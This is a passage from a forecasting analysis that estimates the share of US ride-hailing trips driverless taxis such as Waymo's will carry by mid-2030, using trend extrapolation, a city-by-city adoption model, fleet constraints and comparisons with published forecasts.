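The fastest trend passes the whole American market in May 2030. But it needs about 30,000 cars at the end of 2027, and Waymo plans to have 20,000 by then (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The 11-month trend doesn't pass the whole market until early 2033, but it already needs about 5,900 cars at the end of 2026, and Waymo had about 4,000 in October.

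The slowest trend gives no impossible values before 2030, but that is a weak reason to prefer it. It is based on one year of data from one state, and that year included the freeway stop.

All three curves must flatten eventually, but there are too few figures here to show where. To estimate that, a forecaster has to look at the individual cities where the rides take place, which are at different stages of adoption.

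### A model built city by city

Herger lists 14 metropolitan areas where Waymo carries the public. Five (San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta) opened before 2026, and the other nine opened that year. Hong reports that Waymo has 15 more American cities "up next". In the remaining places, either the law forbids driverless taxis, as in New York, or nobody has announced plans for service.

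The model's inputs are each group's share of national trips, the chance that service opens there, and the date growth starts. Within a city, growth follows the average Bass curve (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) towards a ceiling of half of all ride-hailing trips. Driverless cars then account for about 2% of a city's trips after one year, 4% after two, 8% after three and 17% after five.

| Group | Share of US trips | Chance of opening | Growth starts | Driverless share there in mid-2030, if open | Points added nationally |
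|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five areas open before 2026 | 16% | Open | January 2025 | 19% | 3.1 |
| Nine opened in 2026 | 14% | Open | Mid-2026 | 12% | 1.6 |
| Fifteen "up next" | 20% | 90% | January 2028 | 6% | 1.0 |
| Closed by law, such as New York | 15% | 30% | January 2029 | 3% | 0.1 |
| Everywhere else | 35% | 40% | January 2029 | 3% | 0.4 |

The total is a little over 6%. The market shares are rough guesses based on city size, and the chances and opening dates are also judgements. Phoenix and San Francisco opened well before January 2025, but using that date for the older group gives about 600,000 rides a week today in a market of 75 million, which roughly matches the estimate from the California data.

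The model caps the driverless share at one half, partly because demand is uneven. Suppose a city's demand is twice its weekly average for a quarter of the hours and two thirds of the average the rest of the time. A fleet just large enough for the quiet hours is always busy and carries two thirds of all trips. Carrying every trip would take a fleet three times as large, and the extra cars would work only a quarter of the time. Human drivers who work only at busy times, such as Friday nights, can carry those trips more cheaply. Some riders will also prefer a human driver or want to go somewhere the cars don't, so the model uses half instead of two thirds.

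### Are there enough cars?

A 6% share in mid-2030 would need about 37,500 cars. If each car gave 150 rides a week, 20,000 cars could provide 3.4% of ride-hailing trips, 40,000 could provide 6.7% and 60,000 could provide 10%.

*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo also planned to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. That looks unlikely, because the late-November figure in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) is probably close to the size of the whole fleet. Supply could still grow quickly, since Hyundai has said it will build tens of thousands of cars for Waymo and the Chinese carmaker Geely supplies another model. Some of those cars will go to London and Tokyo, where they won't count towards an American share. Waymo could also run short of money. It raised $16 billion from investors in February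 and borrowed $5 billion in October, while the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter.

If the number of driverless taxis from all companies in mid-2030 is equally likely to be 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000, the expected share falls from just over 6% to about 5%. A shortage of cars lowers the share, but a surplus does not raise it, so uncertainty about supply can only reduce the expected share.

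The number of rides per car could also change. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. If the share of miles with a passenger returned to its earlier level of about 58%, Waymo would carry about 11% more passengers over the same mileage.

The number of remote staff seems to limit fleet growth less than the number of cars does. California's data record 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote team helped a car that quarter, or about one every 200 miles and less than one per car per day. That is much rarer than the "every few miles" Brooks had heard, though remote staff may also help cars that don't stop. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that one remote operator could look after three cars and expected that to rise to ten by 2030.

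### Has growth in the older cities slowed for good?

The city model is weakest at predicting growth in places that are already open. The curve in the table implies that rides in the five older areas should have nearly tripled in the year to September 2026, but in California they grew by half.

The curve fits the past year's growth much better if the older areas started in mid-2022, around when San Francisco's first public driverless rides began, and have a ceiling of about 16% of trips instead of 50%. Both curves give about the same number of rides today, so we can't tell from that number alone whether the ceiling is high or low. If the other groups also have a 16% ceiling, the national share in mid-2030 is only about 2.6%.

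Some of the evidence points to the low ceiling. In an earlier analysis, Hubbard found that growth in California was slowing in the first quarter of 2026, before the freeway stop. Miles driven without an assigned ride rose by 50% in the third quarter while rides fell by 3%, which suggests Waymo had more cars on the road than its passengers needed. The extra miles could also have come from cars preparing for new areas, or from cars poorly distributed while freeway service was only partly back.

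The evidence for the higher ceiling is that rides recovered quickly in September and Waymo is still extending its service areas. In August the state approved an expansion covering 18 counties. In October Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles in five markets, including Los Angeles and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A low ceiling measured inside today's service areas would rise as those areas grew.

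After allowing for a possible shortage of cars, weighting the two curves equally gives an expected share of about 4% in mid-2030, with a sensible range of perhaps 2% to 10%. Reaching 10% would take faster growth than either curve. If every city in the table moved along its curve one and a half times as fast, the share would be 11%, which would require 67,000 cars.

### What other forecasters did

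Several published forecasts are higher, mostly because their authors made them in 2025, before growth slowed.

| Forecaster | Share in 2027 | Share in 2030 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | | About 8% | Number of cars and what they earn |
| Wells Fargo, June 2025 | 3.5% | 10% | Market by market |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | 2.2% | 17.3% | Doubling every year |
| Experts on the LEAP panel, median | 7.3% | | Each expert's own |
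| City-by-city model above | About 1% | About 4% | Groups of cities, capped by cars |

Goldman Sachs started from the number of robotaxis, which it expected to grow from 1,500 in 2025 to about 35,000 in 2030, when they would earn $7 billion a year. That is about $200,000 a car, or $26 a ride if each car gives 150 rides a week, as it does today. Growth of about 90% a year would put about 2,900 cars on the road in 2026, and Waymo alone had 4,000 by October, so the fleet is growing faster than forecast. But at today's rate of rides per car, 35,000 cars would carry only 5.9% of the market that Wells Fargo expects. A share of 8% would require busier cars or a smaller market.

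Wells Fargo's method is the closest to the city model. Its analysts expected Waymo's service areas to cover 57% of American demand by 2030, up from 9% at the end of 2025, and Waymo to win 16% of the trips inside them. Multiplying 57% by 16% gives about 9%, close to their headline figure. In the city model, service reaches areas with about two thirds of demand, but its average share there is under 10%. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly in how many people in an open city will choose a driverless car, and much less in how many cities are open.

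In June 2025, with almost half the year gone, the bank expected 18 million rides in 2025, but Waymo gave 15 million. If the total for 2026 is about 26 million, or half a million a week, rides would have to double every year until 2030 to reach 465 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks over 330 experts and 60 *superforecasters*, people with very accurate records in earlier tournaments, to forecast AI's progress. Among other things, they forecast what percentage of American ride-hailing trips will use vehicles at Level 4 or above in 2027 and 2030, given a starting figure of 0.27% for the last quarter of 2024. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, explains his forecast, which also assumes yearly doubling.

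Mayland first checked the wording, including whether the definition of Level 4 might change and whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would publish their numbers as openly as Waymo. He then looked at how other technologies had spread and settled on a doubling every year, based on Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis. Doubling 0.27% three times gives 2.2% and six times gives 17.3%, which are his two answers. If the panel scores the average over all of 2030 instead of the last quarter, the same doubling gives about 14%.

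He thought the experts' median of 7.3% for 2027 was too high because they had not allowed enough for the time it takes to move from city to city and from one regulator to the next. He was very probably right about 2027. But his own 2030 forecast makes no allowance for those obstacles. It extrapolates a trend, and is about twice Goldman Sachs's figure. He considered ways he could be wrong, such as an accident that led regulators to clamp down, and noted that a year without growth would change the forecast dramatically. If the share doubles in all the other years, as he assumed, one flat year cuts 17.3% to 8.6%.

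The LEAP starting figure implies a smaller market than Wells Fargo does. Waymo announced in late October 2024 that it was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week. If that was 0.27% of all trips, the market was about 56 million trips a week, a little over 60% of what Wells Fargo implies for 2030. Growth over six years may explain the gap, but the two sources may also count trips differently. Measured against the smaller market, today's driverless share is about 1.1%, which matches Mayland's path. Even in that market, reaching 7.3% in 2027 would take about 27,000 busy cars, more than Waymo hopes to have at the end of that year.

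### Why this forecast depends so little on New York

In the city model, areas that were open by the end of 2026 account for three quarters of driverless trips in 2030. If New York and the other closed places changed their laws in time for service to start in January 2028, the national share would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points, because service there would still be new in 2030.

A forecast for New York City alone depends almost entirely on the same law, as a forecast for pilotless airliners would depend on a certificate. Each newly opened market adds only a small amount to the national total, and errors in the predicted opening dates partly cancel, so extrapolating a trend can work reasonably well if the forecaster chooses the right one.

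The errors cancel only if the cities are independent, and they are not. The order that took Waymo off freeways applied to California, but riders in Phoenix, Miami and Austin lost freeway trips too. All the cars run similar software, so a fault that alarms one regulator usually exists everywhere. Hale reports that 11 entries into closed freeway lanes led to the November recall. If the fleet were ten times as large and failed at the same rate per mile, there would be about 110 in the same period. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that the cars would need to become "magnitudes safer" to expand. Regulators may not set such a standard, but a larger fleet probably needs a lower failure rate to keep complaints at the same number.

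Success in cities that allow driverless ride-hailing could delay approval in cities that don't. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports a Gridwise analysis which found that drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Drivers in New York can cite this to argue against changing the law there. A forecaster should therefore not assume that success in California makes approval elsewhere more likely.

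### Events that should move the forecast

Here is how much some events would change the result, starting from the version of the city model that gives just over 6%.

| Event | National share in mid-2030 |
|---|---|
| A serious crash or ban costs every city a year of growth | 4.0% |
| The fleet stops growing at 20,000 cars | 3.4% |
| Freeways stay closed to driverless cars | 5.1% to 5.7% |
| Closed states change their laws and service starts in January 2028 | 7.0% |
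| Every city grows one and a half times as fast, with enough cars | 11% |

The freeway estimate assumes 10% to 20% fewer rides, roughly what California lost over the summer. The effect could be smaller, because part of that loss may have been seasonal. Tesla could also matter if cars become scarce, since another 10,000 taxis as busy as Waymo's would add as much as 1.7 points. But Tesla would first have to satisfy the federal inquiry into the Cybercab.

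The most useful number will be Waymo's weekly rides at the end of 2027. The city model implies about one million with its low ceiling and about 1.4 million with its higher one, while Wells Fargo forecasts about three million. Waymo's fleet plan would also allow about three million if the company had 20,000 cars by then and kept them as busy as they are now. A figure near three million would mean that the Bass curve borrowed here is too slow, and the forecast for 2030 should move towards 10%. California's quarterly data will provide earlier evidence, especially from the first quarter in which Waymo is driving on freeways again and its cars no longer drive almost half their miles empty.
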